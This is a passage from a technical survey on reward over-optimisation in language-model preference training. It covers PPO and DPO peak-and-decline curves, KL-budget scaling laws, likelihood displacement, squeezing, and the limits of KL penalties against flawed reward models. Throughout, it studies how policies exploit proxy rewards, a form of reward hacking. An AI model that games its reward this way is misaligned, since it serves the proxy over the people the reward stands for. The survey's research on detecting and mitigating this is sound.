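which is one half if the variances are equal. This lowers a, but the gold reward still never falls. A fall requires something else, most likely responses unlike any in the proxy's training data, where a pattern it has learned stops holding. A proxy may have learned that longer answers are better, for example, and continue to reward length after extra length has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the b term to errors of this kind.

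If so, collecting fresh labels during training should help, because the new proxy learns from the responses that the current policy produces. Gao and colleagues work out the effect of dividing a run of total distance d into k equal rounds, with a new proxy for each. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the formula becomes

R = d(a − b log d + b log k).

Four rounds would then give a peak four times as far away and four times as high. This is too optimistic to take literally. The formula's slope is infinite at the start, so at a fixed d the predicted reward grows without limit as the rounds get shorter. The paper did not test the prediction.

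### The same curve in direct methods

DPO has no separate proxy to exploit, so it was unclear whether the same curve would appear. In June 2024, Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. IPO uses the squared error (βΔ − 1)², while SLiC uses the loss max(0, 1 − βΔ), which becomes zero once βΔ reaches 1. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit post summaries, using seven values of β for each combination of method and model size. In place of a gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred a policy's summary to the one in the dataset.

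All three methods gave hump-shaped curves. In runs with a small β, the peak came a quarter of the way through the data, at about step 180 of 720, soon after the learning rate finished its 150-step warm-up. Checkpoints were widely spaced, so the true peak may have been earlier. DPO and SLiC also produced hump-shaped curves with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on dialogue data.

IPO over-optimised less than the other two methods and usually ended at a smaller KL divergence for the same β. The smallest model moved farthest from the reference model and began to over-optimise almost at once, while the largest model, when trained with IPO, showed little or no decline.

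Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy over-optimises just as much as a smaller one, but their proxy was a separate model that stayed the same size. In DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model. The benefit of size in direct methods may therefore be the benefit that Gao and colleagues found for larger proxies, which would reconcile the two results.

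Training loss predicted win rate as poorly for IPO and SLiC as it did for DPO, and the policy's accuracy at identifying the preferred response was little better. IPO's accuracy seemed slightly related to its win rate only because larger models did better on both, and there was no visible relation within each model size.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the results do not favour the logarithm. Both formulas eventually fall without limit, which a win rate cannot do, so they are best understood as convenient descriptions of a rise and fall. Each win rate came from only 256 prompts, which gives a margin of error of about six percentage points, too wide to separate similar curves.

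Another weakness of the comparison is that people labelled the training pairs but GPT-4 judged the results, so some of the decline could reflect disagreement between the two. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) removed this problem by using one gold reward model both to label the pairs and to judge the summaries. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model for two passes with three random seeds. At β = 0.01, most methods still peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined, including variants designed to prevent this. Disagreement between the labellers and the judge is therefore not a sufficient explanation for the decline in direct methods.

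The performance of IS-DPO, the paper's proposed method, did not decline. IS-DPO multiplies each pair's loss by how likely the current policy is to produce the two responses, relative to the reference, and caps the multiplier. As the policy moves away from the responses in the dataset, the multipliers shrink and so do the updates. At β = 0.01, the policy stopped at d ≈ 5.5, or about 30 nats. At β = 0.1, IS-DPO moved farther than the other methods and still had a higher win rate, so a tighter limit on movement does not fully explain its advantage.

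### How much KL a dataset can support

The missing piece in Gao and colleagues' results was the effect of the number of labels. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed a law for it. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the best achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√( min{ log M, K } ).

The smaller of the two quantities, the number of labels or the KL budget, limits quality, so increasing only the other cannot improve it.

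The argument uses a simplified model in which each possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the responses suitable. The reference policy does not depend on the rewards, so its average reward is μ. The trained policy can use M comparisons, whose pairs were chosen independently of the rewards and the prompt.

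The limit from the KL budget comes from a general inequality. For any quantity f, the average of f under a new distribution is at most the KL divergence from the old distribution plus the logarithm of the old average of e^f. Take f to be t times the reward's distance from μ, for some positive number t. For normal rewards this gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This minimum grows with the square root of K, as does the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves.

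The limit from the data comes from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The policy has learned nothing about any other response, so choosing one gains nothing on average. About 2pM of the compared responses suit a given prompt, and even a policy that always found the best of them would be choosing the largest of about 2pM normal draws. The expected gain is then at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Both limits apply at once, so

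gain ≤ σ√( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

Label noise cannot raise this ceiling. To show that a policy can come close to it, Aouad and colleagues compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, rank them, and choose the highest-ranked one that suits the prompt, within the KL budget. For large budgets and datasets, the policy's gain is within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling.

The practical advice is to let K grow in step with log(pM), which adds about 2.3 nats for each tenfold increase in labels. If σ = 1 and p = 0.01, the data limit with 10,000 comparisons is equivalent to a budget of 5.3 nats and allows a gain of up to 3.3. With a million comparisons, it is equivalent to 9.9 nats and allows a gain of up to 4.5, so a hundred times as many labels raises the maximum gain by little more than a third.

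This advice gives a rate of growth but no starting value, because nobody knows p for a real dataset. In the theory, optimising the proxy harder never lowers the expected gold reward, because the ideal proxy scores each response by its expected gold reward given the labels. A budget above log(pM) therefore brings no benefit, but it becomes harmful only when the proxy is worse than this ideal, as a trained reward model is.

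To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They evaluated each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, using best-of-n sampling with n up to 8,192, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8 nats. They also used *exponential tilting*, which reweights the sampled responses according to the exact solution of the KL-regularised objective. For each dataset size they recorded the highest gold reward over all strengths of optimisation. They then fitted straight lines to these maximum rewards, one against √(log M) and one against each of three alternatives. The table gives the share of variation each line explained (R²).

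| Proxy and labels | Optimisation | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact labels | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy labels | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy labels | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, exact labels | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results are strong evidence that the benefit of extra labels grows very slowly, but weaker evidence for √(log M) over log M. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, log M only doubles, from 6.4 to 12.6, and the two formulas are hard to tell apart over such a range. With exact labels, statistical tests favoured the square root for the two larger proxies but could not separate the formulas for the smallest.

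The fits concern the height of the peak, so they do not directly test the advice about where to set the KL budget. Every dataset had 300 comparisons per prompt, and Aouad and colleagues enlarged it by adding prompts, so more comparisons always meant more varied ones. A dataset with many prompts and one comparison for each might behave differently. The gold rewards were not normally distributed in the four prompts they examined, which suggests that the pattern does not strictly depend on normality. The experiment involved no human labels or policy training, so it is unclear whether the same law holds for PPO or DPO.

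### Why equal KL does not mean equal optimisation

The KL divergence measures how much a policy's behaviour has changed, whether or not the change matters for quality. Suppose that half of the reference policy's responses open with a greeting, and all of a new policy's do. If nothing else changes, the divergence is 0.69 nats. If instead the reference policy gives dangerous advice once in a thousand responses and the new policy does so once in ten, the divergence is only 0.37 nats, though this change is far worse.

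Such differences tend to be consistent from run to run within one algorithm and setup, which is why the fitted curves are so regular, but they are not consistent between algorithms. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the gold reward and to over-optimise. Best-of-n only selects among responses sampled from the initial policy, and its divergence grows roughly as log n. In reinforcement learning, each update builds on the last, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A budget of 10 nats may therefore be excessive for best-of-n but cautious for reinforcement learning.

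The two methods looked much more alike on a plot of gold reward against proxy reward. Reinforcement learning at first needed a higher proxy reward to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward later peaked higher. On a plot against KL, readers could easily mistake its slower use of the KL budget for resistance to over-optimisation.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues reached a similar result by comparing each method's reward with the highest reward possible at the same KL divergence. On a safety task and a summarisation task, best-of-n came close to this limit, while PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short. The limit applies to a single fixed reward, so the comparison shows how much of that reward each method gains at a given KL divergence, but not which method over-optimises first.

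*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the standard formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n is only an upper bound, so it can overstate the true divergence. With two equally likely responses, the true divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 1.4 nats at n = 10 and 5.9 at n = 1,000. The formula is accurate when each response is so improbable that the n samples almost never include duplicates, which is usually a reasonable assumption for long answers but not for short factual ones. Correcting the error would make best-of-n look even more efficient relative to reinforcement learning.

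Units can also be misleading, because some papers report KL divergence per response and others per token. A peak at 0.2 nats per token is 20 nats for a 100-token response but 100 nats for a 500-token one.

Comparing methods at equal KL is most informative when they differ in only one respect. Tang and colleagues came fairly close to this in their study of online and offline training by using the same loss for both. They also gave offline training an advantage by pooling its results over many settings, while online training used one fixed group of settings. Online training still achieved better quality at equal KL, which could partly reflect a different use of the KL budget. That difference cannot explain its higher peak quality, because the height of a peak does not depend on what the horizontal axis measures.

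## Why a falling preference loss can make the model worse

Plots of quality against KL divergence show that DPO runs often peak in quality and then decline. The loss continues to fall during the decline because it measures only how well the policy separates the two responses in each pair. A policy can separate them further while both become less likely, and the lost probability then goes to responses that nobody has judged.

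### What the loss leaves open

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with reference probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The data contain one comparison, in which the first response beats the second. Nobody has rated the third. The table compares two policies that training might produce.

| Policy | Chosen | Rejected | Unrated | Margin Δ | Loss at β = 0.1 | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
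| Reference | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6931 | 0 |
| A | 0.7992 | 0.0008 | 0.2 | 6.907 | 0.4063 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.8999 | 6.908 | 0.4063 | 1.21 |

Both policies make the chosen response about a thousand times as likely as the rejected one, so their losses are almost equal. If the unrated response is as poor as the rejected one, policy A gives a good answer 80% of the time and policy B only 10%, compared with 40% for the reference. Under the KL-regularised objective, the divergence penalty would be more than twice as large for policy B as for policy A. The DPO loss has no separate KL term, and β only scales the log-ratios of the two rated responses.

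A model with a separate logit for each response would avoid policy B. The DPO gradient raises the chosen logit, lowers the rejected one by the same amount and does not change the third. Starting from the reference, such a model reaches the same margin with probabilities of about 0.983 for the chosen response, 0.001 for the rejected one and 0.016 for the third. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also shows that a response absent from the data gets no preference signal. But a language model uses the same parameters for every response, so an update on two responses also changes the others. The loss allows policy B, and whether training moves towards it depends on how the network generalises.

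### A margin with no upper limit

A separate problem arises when one response is always preferred to another. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that the Bradley–Terry model then requires an infinite reward gap between the two, so the optimal policy never produces the rejected response, whatever the value of β. In this case the DPO loss has no finite minimiser, because a larger margin always lowers it.

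Preference data often look unanimous even when people disagree. If 80% of judges would prefer one response to another, a pair labelled once still looks unanimous, and a pair labelled three times does so about half the time.

The collapse takes longer when β is larger. With separate logits and plain gradient steps at a learning rate of 1, reaching a ratio of 1,000 to 1 takes about 80 steps at β = 0.1, 500 at β = 1 and 20 trillion at β = 5. So a large enough β can prevent the collapse in any practical run with plain gradients. Adam weakens this protection because it enlarges small gradients. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues ran DPO with Adam for 18,000 steps on a three-response problem in which one response beat both others. At every β they tried, DPO converged to always producing that response.

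They suggest that methods with a separate reward model suffer less because the reward model usually underfits, which keeps its reward gaps finite. Their own solution, IPO, gives the margin a finite target. For a single pair, its loss is proportional to

( Δ − 1/(2β) )².

IPO's target margin is 5 at β = 0.1 and 50 at β = 0.01, though the version that Rafailov and colleagues tested doubles these targets. If the margin exceeds the target, the gradient reverses and reduces it. When two responses start out equally likely and one always wins, IPO's optimum gives the winner a probability of 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.993 at β = 0.1, whereas DPO's optimum gives it a probability of 1 at both values.

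IPO's finite target doesn't determine the probability of the unrated response. In the three-response example at β = 0.1, probabilities of about 0.795, 0.005 and 0.2 meet the target, but so do 0.1, 0.0007 and 0.8993. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a unique solution if the data cover every response the policy can produce, and give a three-response case with infinitely many solutions when the data do not. This may be why IPO usually still showed a peak and a decline in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, although it over-optimised less than DPO.

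### Too few comparisons to determine a policy

Rafailov and colleagues show that the same gap exists in any realistic dataset. They write each comparison as a row of numbers, with +1 for the chosen response, −1 for the rejected one and 0 for every other possible response. The loss depends on the policy only through the product of each row with the log-ratios of policy to reference probability. Because there are far more possible responses than comparisons, many policies give the same products and therefore the same loss.

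Disagreement among judges limits the margin between two responses but doesn't fix their total probability. If one judge prefers the first response and another prefers the second, the loss is lowest when Δ = 0. If the reference model gives both responses equal probability, the policy can reach Δ = 0 by splitting all its probability evenly between them, or by giving both the same tiny probability and moving the rest to a third response.

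Rafailov and colleagues built a small task to see which solution training finds. In it, a recurrent network chooses one of three actions at each step. They first trained the network to imitate the chosen sequence, then trained it on a single preference pair. With DPO, IPO and SLiC, both sequences in the pair became less likely, and some sequences outside the data gained substantial probability.

Which of these solutions a language model reaches may depend partly on simple patterns such as response length. On new prompts, length explained much more of the variation in log-ratios for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model than for models with 2.8 or 6.9 billion parameters. But length is only part of the problem, because a version of DPO with a length correction also over-optimised.

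### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it *likelihood displacement* when the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls along with the loss. They describe this as benign if the probability moves to equally good responses and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

The chosen answer's probability can fall even when training uses a single prompt and one-token answers. Razin and colleagues asked models whether they agreed with a statement, then used DPO to train each model to prefer one word over another. The table gives averages over ten runs, measured at the point in each run when the chosen word's probability had fallen the most.

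| Model | Preference trained | Probability of chosen word | Some words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

The third row is benign, since "Yes" only lost probability to other spellings of the same answer. In the other rows, some of the probability went to words with a different or opposite meaning.

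The preference loss can fall while the model gets worse because of how language models compute logits. The model summarises the context in a vector called the hidden state, and a token's logit is the dot product of this vector with the token's own vector. For a one-token pair, DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. Suppose these vectors are single numbers: −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +1 for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden state by −1 − (−2) = +1, multiplied by the step size. With a step size of 1, the logits change by −2, −1 and +1. The loss falls because the logit of "No" rises relative to that of "Never", but both fall relative to that of "Yes". Training also updates the token vectors, which favours the chosen token, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

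For longer responses, the theory predicts more displacement when the model represents the two responses similarly. Razin and colleagues measure this similarity with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. They add up the hidden states along each response, take the dot product of the two sums, and subtract the squared norm of the chosen response's sum. When they trained models on sets of 512 pairs with different scores, the chosen responses lost more probability in sets with higher scores and gained probability in sets with the lowest scores. The number of edits separating two responses did not predict displacement.

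The damage can be severe in safety training. Razin and colleagues trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of each model's own responses. DPO reduced the refusal rate of Llama 3 8B from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma 2B from 80.5% to 54.8%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so training made one refusal less likely in favour of another.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented it, but raised refusal rates less. Training on human-labelled refusals and non-refusals from other models caused no displacement either. Filtering therefore seems to help because the remaining pairs have clearer contrasts, and not only because there is less data.

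### How pushing down one response concentrates the rest

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes another mechanism, the *squeezing effect*. When training lowers a token's log-probability, the gradient reduces that token's logit and raises the logits of all other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely of them gains the most.

The following example shows one large step (size 2) that pushes down either the least or the most likely of four possible tokens.

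| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.941 | 0.677 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.048 | 0.256 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.010 | 0.055 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.0003 | 0.013 |

Token D has only 1% of the probability, yet pushing it down cuts the probabilities of B and C by more than two thirds, and almost all the probability goes to A. Pushing A down instead raises the probability of every other token.

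When each response in a DPO pair is a single token, these side effects cancel, because training pushes one token's probability up and the other's down in the same context. In longer responses, the contexts differ after the first mismatched token, so the side effects only partly cancel. Squeezing is worst when the model already gives the rejected response a low probability, which is common if a person or another model wrote it.

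Ren and Sutherland tracked the log-probabilities of several kinds of response during DPO, including paraphrases of the chosen and rejected ones, and all of them fell. To find where the probability had gone, they added up the log-probabilities of the policy's most likely token at each position in the chosen response. This total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, so the policy was assigning much more probability to its most likely tokens. Ren and Sutherland suggest this could explain why some models repeat phrases after preference training.

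They tested the explanation by running supervised fine-tuning on both responses in each pair, instead of only the chosen one, to make the rejected responses more likely before DPO. The table gives the win rate of this version against the usual procedure.

| Passes of DPO | ChatGPT as judge | Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

The extra training made the model slightly worse before DPO but better after it, as the theory predicts. The judges disagree about the size of the gain, so the result is stronger evidence for the mechanism than for how much the extra training helps.

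Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, offer a related explanation. They differentiate the loss with respect to the two responses' probabilities and find that the gradient for the rejected response is larger by a factor of π(y⁺|x)/π(y⁻|x), which is about 1,000 for policies A and B above. But this factor exaggerates the imbalance, because the two gradients are equal in size with respect to *log*-probabilities. Networks produce probabilities through logits, so the squeezing effect better explains what an update does.

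### When falling likelihood is harmless

A lower probability for the chosen response does not by itself mean the model is worse. In the three-response example, policy B would be excellent if the unrated response were better than both rated ones.

Rafailov and colleagues argue that some decline in the likelihood of the chosen responses is necessary. The reference policy has usually learned to imitate these responses, so they resemble samples from the reference. The average of log( π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x) ) is then roughly −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which becomes more negative as the policy moves away from the reference in any direction. In their experiments, win rates rose at first as the square root of this divergence increased, then fell as the policy over-optimised. The argument applies less well when the chosen responses come from a source that the reference has not learned to imitate.

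Razin and colleagues also note that DPO often improves general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is often harmless. A drop in the chosen response's log-probability is therefore a useful warning sign, but quality has to be measured on the responses the policy generates.

### Tests on recent models

Holding the chosen response's probability steady may not prevent damage. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained Qwen3.5-4B on 549 preference pairs about financial filings, using a DPO loss averaged over tokens and a supervised term that supports the chosen responses. The chosen responses' log-probabilities barely changed, while those of the rejected responses fell by about 14 nats per token. More than 96% of the growth in the margin came from this suppression. Yuan then compared accuracy before and after DPO on three tasks, over eight seeds:

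| Task | Examples in preference data | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting fields from a filing | None | −0.55 |
| Writing a tool call | Yes | −3.52 |
| Assigning one of five labels to a query | None | −30 |

Most of the decline in performance on the labelling task occurred while β times the margin was between 1 and 3, well before the product reached its final value of about 7. Yuan did not run a version without the supervised term, so the experiment does not show whether suppressing the rejected responses caused the decline.

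It also shows how easily a scoring rule can make performance appear to collapse. Partway through training, accuracy on the extraction task was 62% under exact matching but 99% when equivalent answers such as "1" and "Item 1" counted as the same.

Bounding the margin helps some models but not others. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), DPO increased one type of error in a Llama 3.1 model from 102 cases to 132, while a variant with a bounded margin reduced it to 94. DPO also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 62.7% to 61.8%, while the bounded variant left it unchanged. On Qwen3-8B, the margin did not grow excessively under DPO, and bounding it made little difference.

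*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) normalises the implicit rewards to counter displacement. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the normalised versions of DPO and SimPO raised average benchmark scores by more than 3%. On Mistral 7B, normalised DPO did better than ordinary DPO, but benchmark scores still fell slightly. These results suggest that displacement contributes to lost ability, although normalising the rewards may also affect training in other ways.

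### Signal strength, run length and fresh samples

A stronger signal widens the margin in fewer steps, so any accompanying displacement or squeezing also appears sooner. Longer training has a similar effect. *ACPO* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, found that the chosen responses' implicit reward under DPO rose at first but declined markedly after step 1,000.

A small β is risky in a long training run because the loss saturates only at a large margin. Training therefore keeps pushing down the rejected response's probability after the response has become unlikely, which is when squeezing is worst. In Zhu and colleagues' TGDPO study, DPO and SimPO had lost their gains by the time the loss converged, possibly in part because convergence requires extreme margins.

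Fresh samples from the policy reduce both problems. Policy B produces the unrated response 90% of the time, so if a judge compares pairs of fresh samples, about 18% of the pairs will contain that response and the good one. Training on those pairs can correct the drift, whereas the original dataset contains no information about it. The policy is also reasonably likely to produce the fresh rejected responses, so lowering their probability causes less squeezing. Yan and colleagues found this in a small simulated problem with ten responses. When the chosen and rejected responses both started out likely, the best response reached a probability of about 0.6 and little probability moved to unseen responses.

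Sampling from the model once, before training, is not enough. Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment used the models' own responses, but the pairs were often too similar, and the dataset stayed fixed while the policy changed. Some updates can do harm even when training generates new responses at every iteration, as in GRPO. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the squeezing analysis to GRPO and derives a score to identify harmful tokens before an update.

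If the judge wrongly prefers the unrated response to the good one, fresh comparisons will push policy B even further in the wrong direction.

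## What a KL penalty prevents and what it does not

The usual defence against a flawed judge or an unrated response is to penalise the policy for moving away from the reference, using the term β · KL(π ‖ π_ref). This penalty limits how far most reward errors can move the policy, but it doesn't correct them. In the best-known experiment, it produced no better responses at a given KL divergence than stopping the run early. It protects least when the reward model badly overrates responses that the reference almost never produces.

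### The early-stopping experiment

Gao and colleagues trained a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against a proxy of the same size, using PPO and several KL coefficients. With larger coefficients, the KL divergence and the gold reward both levelled off sooner. But all the runs followed the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence, so at a given divergence a penalised policy earned no more gold reward than a checkpoint from a run without a penalty. Gao and colleagues therefore compare the penalty to early stopping.

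The simple logit update used earlier shows why this can happen. Without a penalty, each step adds ηr to a response's logit, so after t steps the logit has moved by ηt · r. With a penalty, the logits move along the same line but settle after moving by r/β. The penalised run therefore ends at a policy that the unpenalised run passes through at step 1/(ηβ). In the example with the overrated response, a run with β = 0.32 settles at the peak in gold reward, and a run with no penalty and η = 0.01 passes through the same policy at about step 310. The practical advantage of the penalty is that the policy stays there, so nobody has to pick the right checkpoint. However, choosing β requires the same knowledge of where quality peaks.

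In the real runs, unlike in this simple model, penalised policies had a higher proxy reward than unpenalised ones at the same KL divergence but no measurable gain in gold reward, so the gap between the two rewards was larger. This is why Gao and colleagues left the penalty out of their other experiments. PPO's limit on the size of each update also restrains the policy indirectly. This seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, but Gao and colleagues do not know why.

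The test covered one policy size, one proxy size and one set of tasks, with mostly default PPO settings. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. Because the gold reward also came from a reward model, the test could not show whether a penalty preserves qualities that neither reward model measures, such as variety.

### What a small divergence guarantees

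There is a mathematical case for limiting KL divergence. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply the inequality behind Aouad and colleagues' KL limit to the errors of a reward model. Let h be the absolute difference between a response's proxy reward and its true reward. Then for any λ > 0,

E_π[h] ≤ ( KL(π ‖ π_ref) + log E_ref[ e^(λh) ] ) / λ,

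where E_π and E_ref are averages over the responses of the policy and the reference. If large errors are rare under the reference, a policy close to the reference cannot meet them often.

The guarantee weakens as the policy moves away from the reference. If the errors are normally distributed under the reference, with mean 0 and standard deviation s, the same inequality limits the average overestimate to s√(2 · KL). This limit is 2s at 2 nats and almost 8s at 30 nats. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, 30 nats is a typical divergence at the quality peak. If E_ref[ e^(λh) ] is infinite for every λ > 0, the inequality gives no finite limit at any divergence.

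### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied this last case in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−cx) for every positive c. Power laws have heavy tails, while normal and exponential distributions have light ones. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reference policy's proxy rewards have a heavy upper tail and a finite mean, a policy can reach any mean proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

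The construction starts from a high threshold t. Take all the responses that score above t and scale up their probabilities by a common factor, until their total probability is c/t for some constant c. Scale down all other responses slightly to compensate. Each boosted response scores more than t, so together they contribute at least c to the mean. If q was the original probability of exceeding t, the cost in KL divergence is about

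(c/t) · log( (c/t) / q ).

As t grows, the first factor shrinks, and with a heavy tail the logarithm grows too slowly to offset this. The table gives values for c = 10 with a heavy tail, q = 1/t³ (reference mean 1.5), and a light tail, q = e^(−t) (reference mean 1).

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | Heavy tail: mean reward | Heavy tail: KL (nats) | Light tail: mean reward | Light tail: KL (nats) |
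|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 16.3 | 1.06 | 11.0 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 16.5 | 0.15 | 11.0 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 16.5 | 0.02 | 11.0 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 16.5 | 0.0003 | 11.0 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy in the last row behaves like the reference 99,999 times out of 100,000. If true quality has a light tail, such a small divergence can barely change average quality, even as the proxy reward rises without limit. Raising β does not help, because with a heavy-tailed reward the normalising sum Z(x) in the exact solution is infinite for every β, so the objective has no maximum.

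The theorem does not require the errors to be independent of quality. But it shows only that such policies exist, and training may never find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL divergence are more likely to grow together in an ordinary penalised run. Real responses also have a maximum length, so their rewards are bounded and can resemble a heavy-tailed distribution only over some range. A reward with a low ceiling, such as PAR's sigmoid, removes the problem, but Kwa and colleagues warn that a ceiling can do harm where real outcomes are extreme, as with trading profits.

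When errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, lowering β never reduces quality, as with the independent normal noise that Gao and colleagues considered. Kwa and colleagues favour the explanation that gold rewards fall in practice because real errors depend on quality. They give an example of how this can defeat optimisation, in which quality has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy is exact for most very good and very bad responses, but for those with quality between −1 and 1 it adds a random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Almost all the responses with extreme proxy scores then come from this middle group, so selecting for ever higher scores cannot raise average quality above 1.

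Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, have heavy-tailed scores. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal. On 30,000 strings of random tokens, the smaller model's scores also looked normal, but an outlier made one plot for the larger model ambiguous. A search for high-scoring strings found none worth exploiting. The best string was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 nats, and doing so would raise the mean reward by less than 0.03. If rewards are normally distributed, the same divergence could raise the mean by about five standard deviations.

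These two models showed no clear sign of a catastrophic loophole. The evidence is indirect because the tests measured the tails of the score distribution, not the error distribution. The search also covered only a tiny fraction of the possible strings.

### Why KL can be too weak offline

Bounded rewards are not enough to make a KL penalty safe when the training data are fixed. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, start from the fact that a reward model fitted to the reference policy's responses is accurate on average only for those responses. On another policy's responses, the average error can be larger by a factor of up to about √C, where

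C = E_π[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ].

C equals 1 when the two policies are identical, and it differs from the *chi-squared divergence* only by a constant shift and scale. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, which shrinks very large ratios. Suppose a policy raises the probability of one response from one in a million to 10% and otherwise copies the reference. The KL divergence is only 1.06 nats, but C is about 10,000, so the reward error could be a hundred times its usual size.

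In *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, Tang, Chen and He (2026) obtain the same factor when they compare a policy's value under the learned and true rewards. The KL term cancels in that comparison, so the penalty reduces the reward error in their bound only if it happens to keep C small.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues propose to penalise the chi-squared divergence as well. Their method, χPO, changes one function in the DPO loss. Write z for the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), with z⁺ for the chosen response and z⁻ for the rejected one. DPO uses log z, and χPO uses φ(z) = z + log z:

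L = −log σ( β · ( φ(z⁺) − φ(z⁻) ) ).

The method also clips the value inside σ to between minus and plus twice the largest possible reward. The z comes from the chi-squared penalty and the logarithm from the KL penalty. The KL penalty is included because a DPO-style derivation requires the policy to determine the rewards, and it no longer does if some probabilities are exactly zero, which can happen with a chi-squared penalty alone.

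For rewards between 0 and 1, the optimum under this mixed penalty can raise a response's probability by at most a factor of order 1 + 1/β, instead of e^(1/β). At β = 0.1, that is about 11 instead of 22,000.

An example from Huang, Zhan and colleagues, here with 1,000 preference pairs, shows the effect. The reference policy gives probability 0.5 to a decent response with reward 0.5. It gives probability 0.0005 to each of two rare responses, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0, and the remaining probability to a common response with reward 0. About 14% of the time, neither rare response appears in the data, and the fitted reward may then swap their values. The optimal policies for that wrong reward are as follows.

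| Policy | Decent response | Overrated response | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.0005 | 0.25 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.15 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| Mixed penalty, β = 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.50 |
| Mixed penalty, β = 0.15 | 0.86 | 0.002 | 0.43 |

A small β that ruins the policy under a KL penalty does not ruin it under the mixed penalty. But in this example the KL penalty also works with a well-chosen β, and at β = 0.15 it does better than the mixed penalty. Huang, Zhan and colleagues need a more complicated construction to show that DPO can fail at every β.

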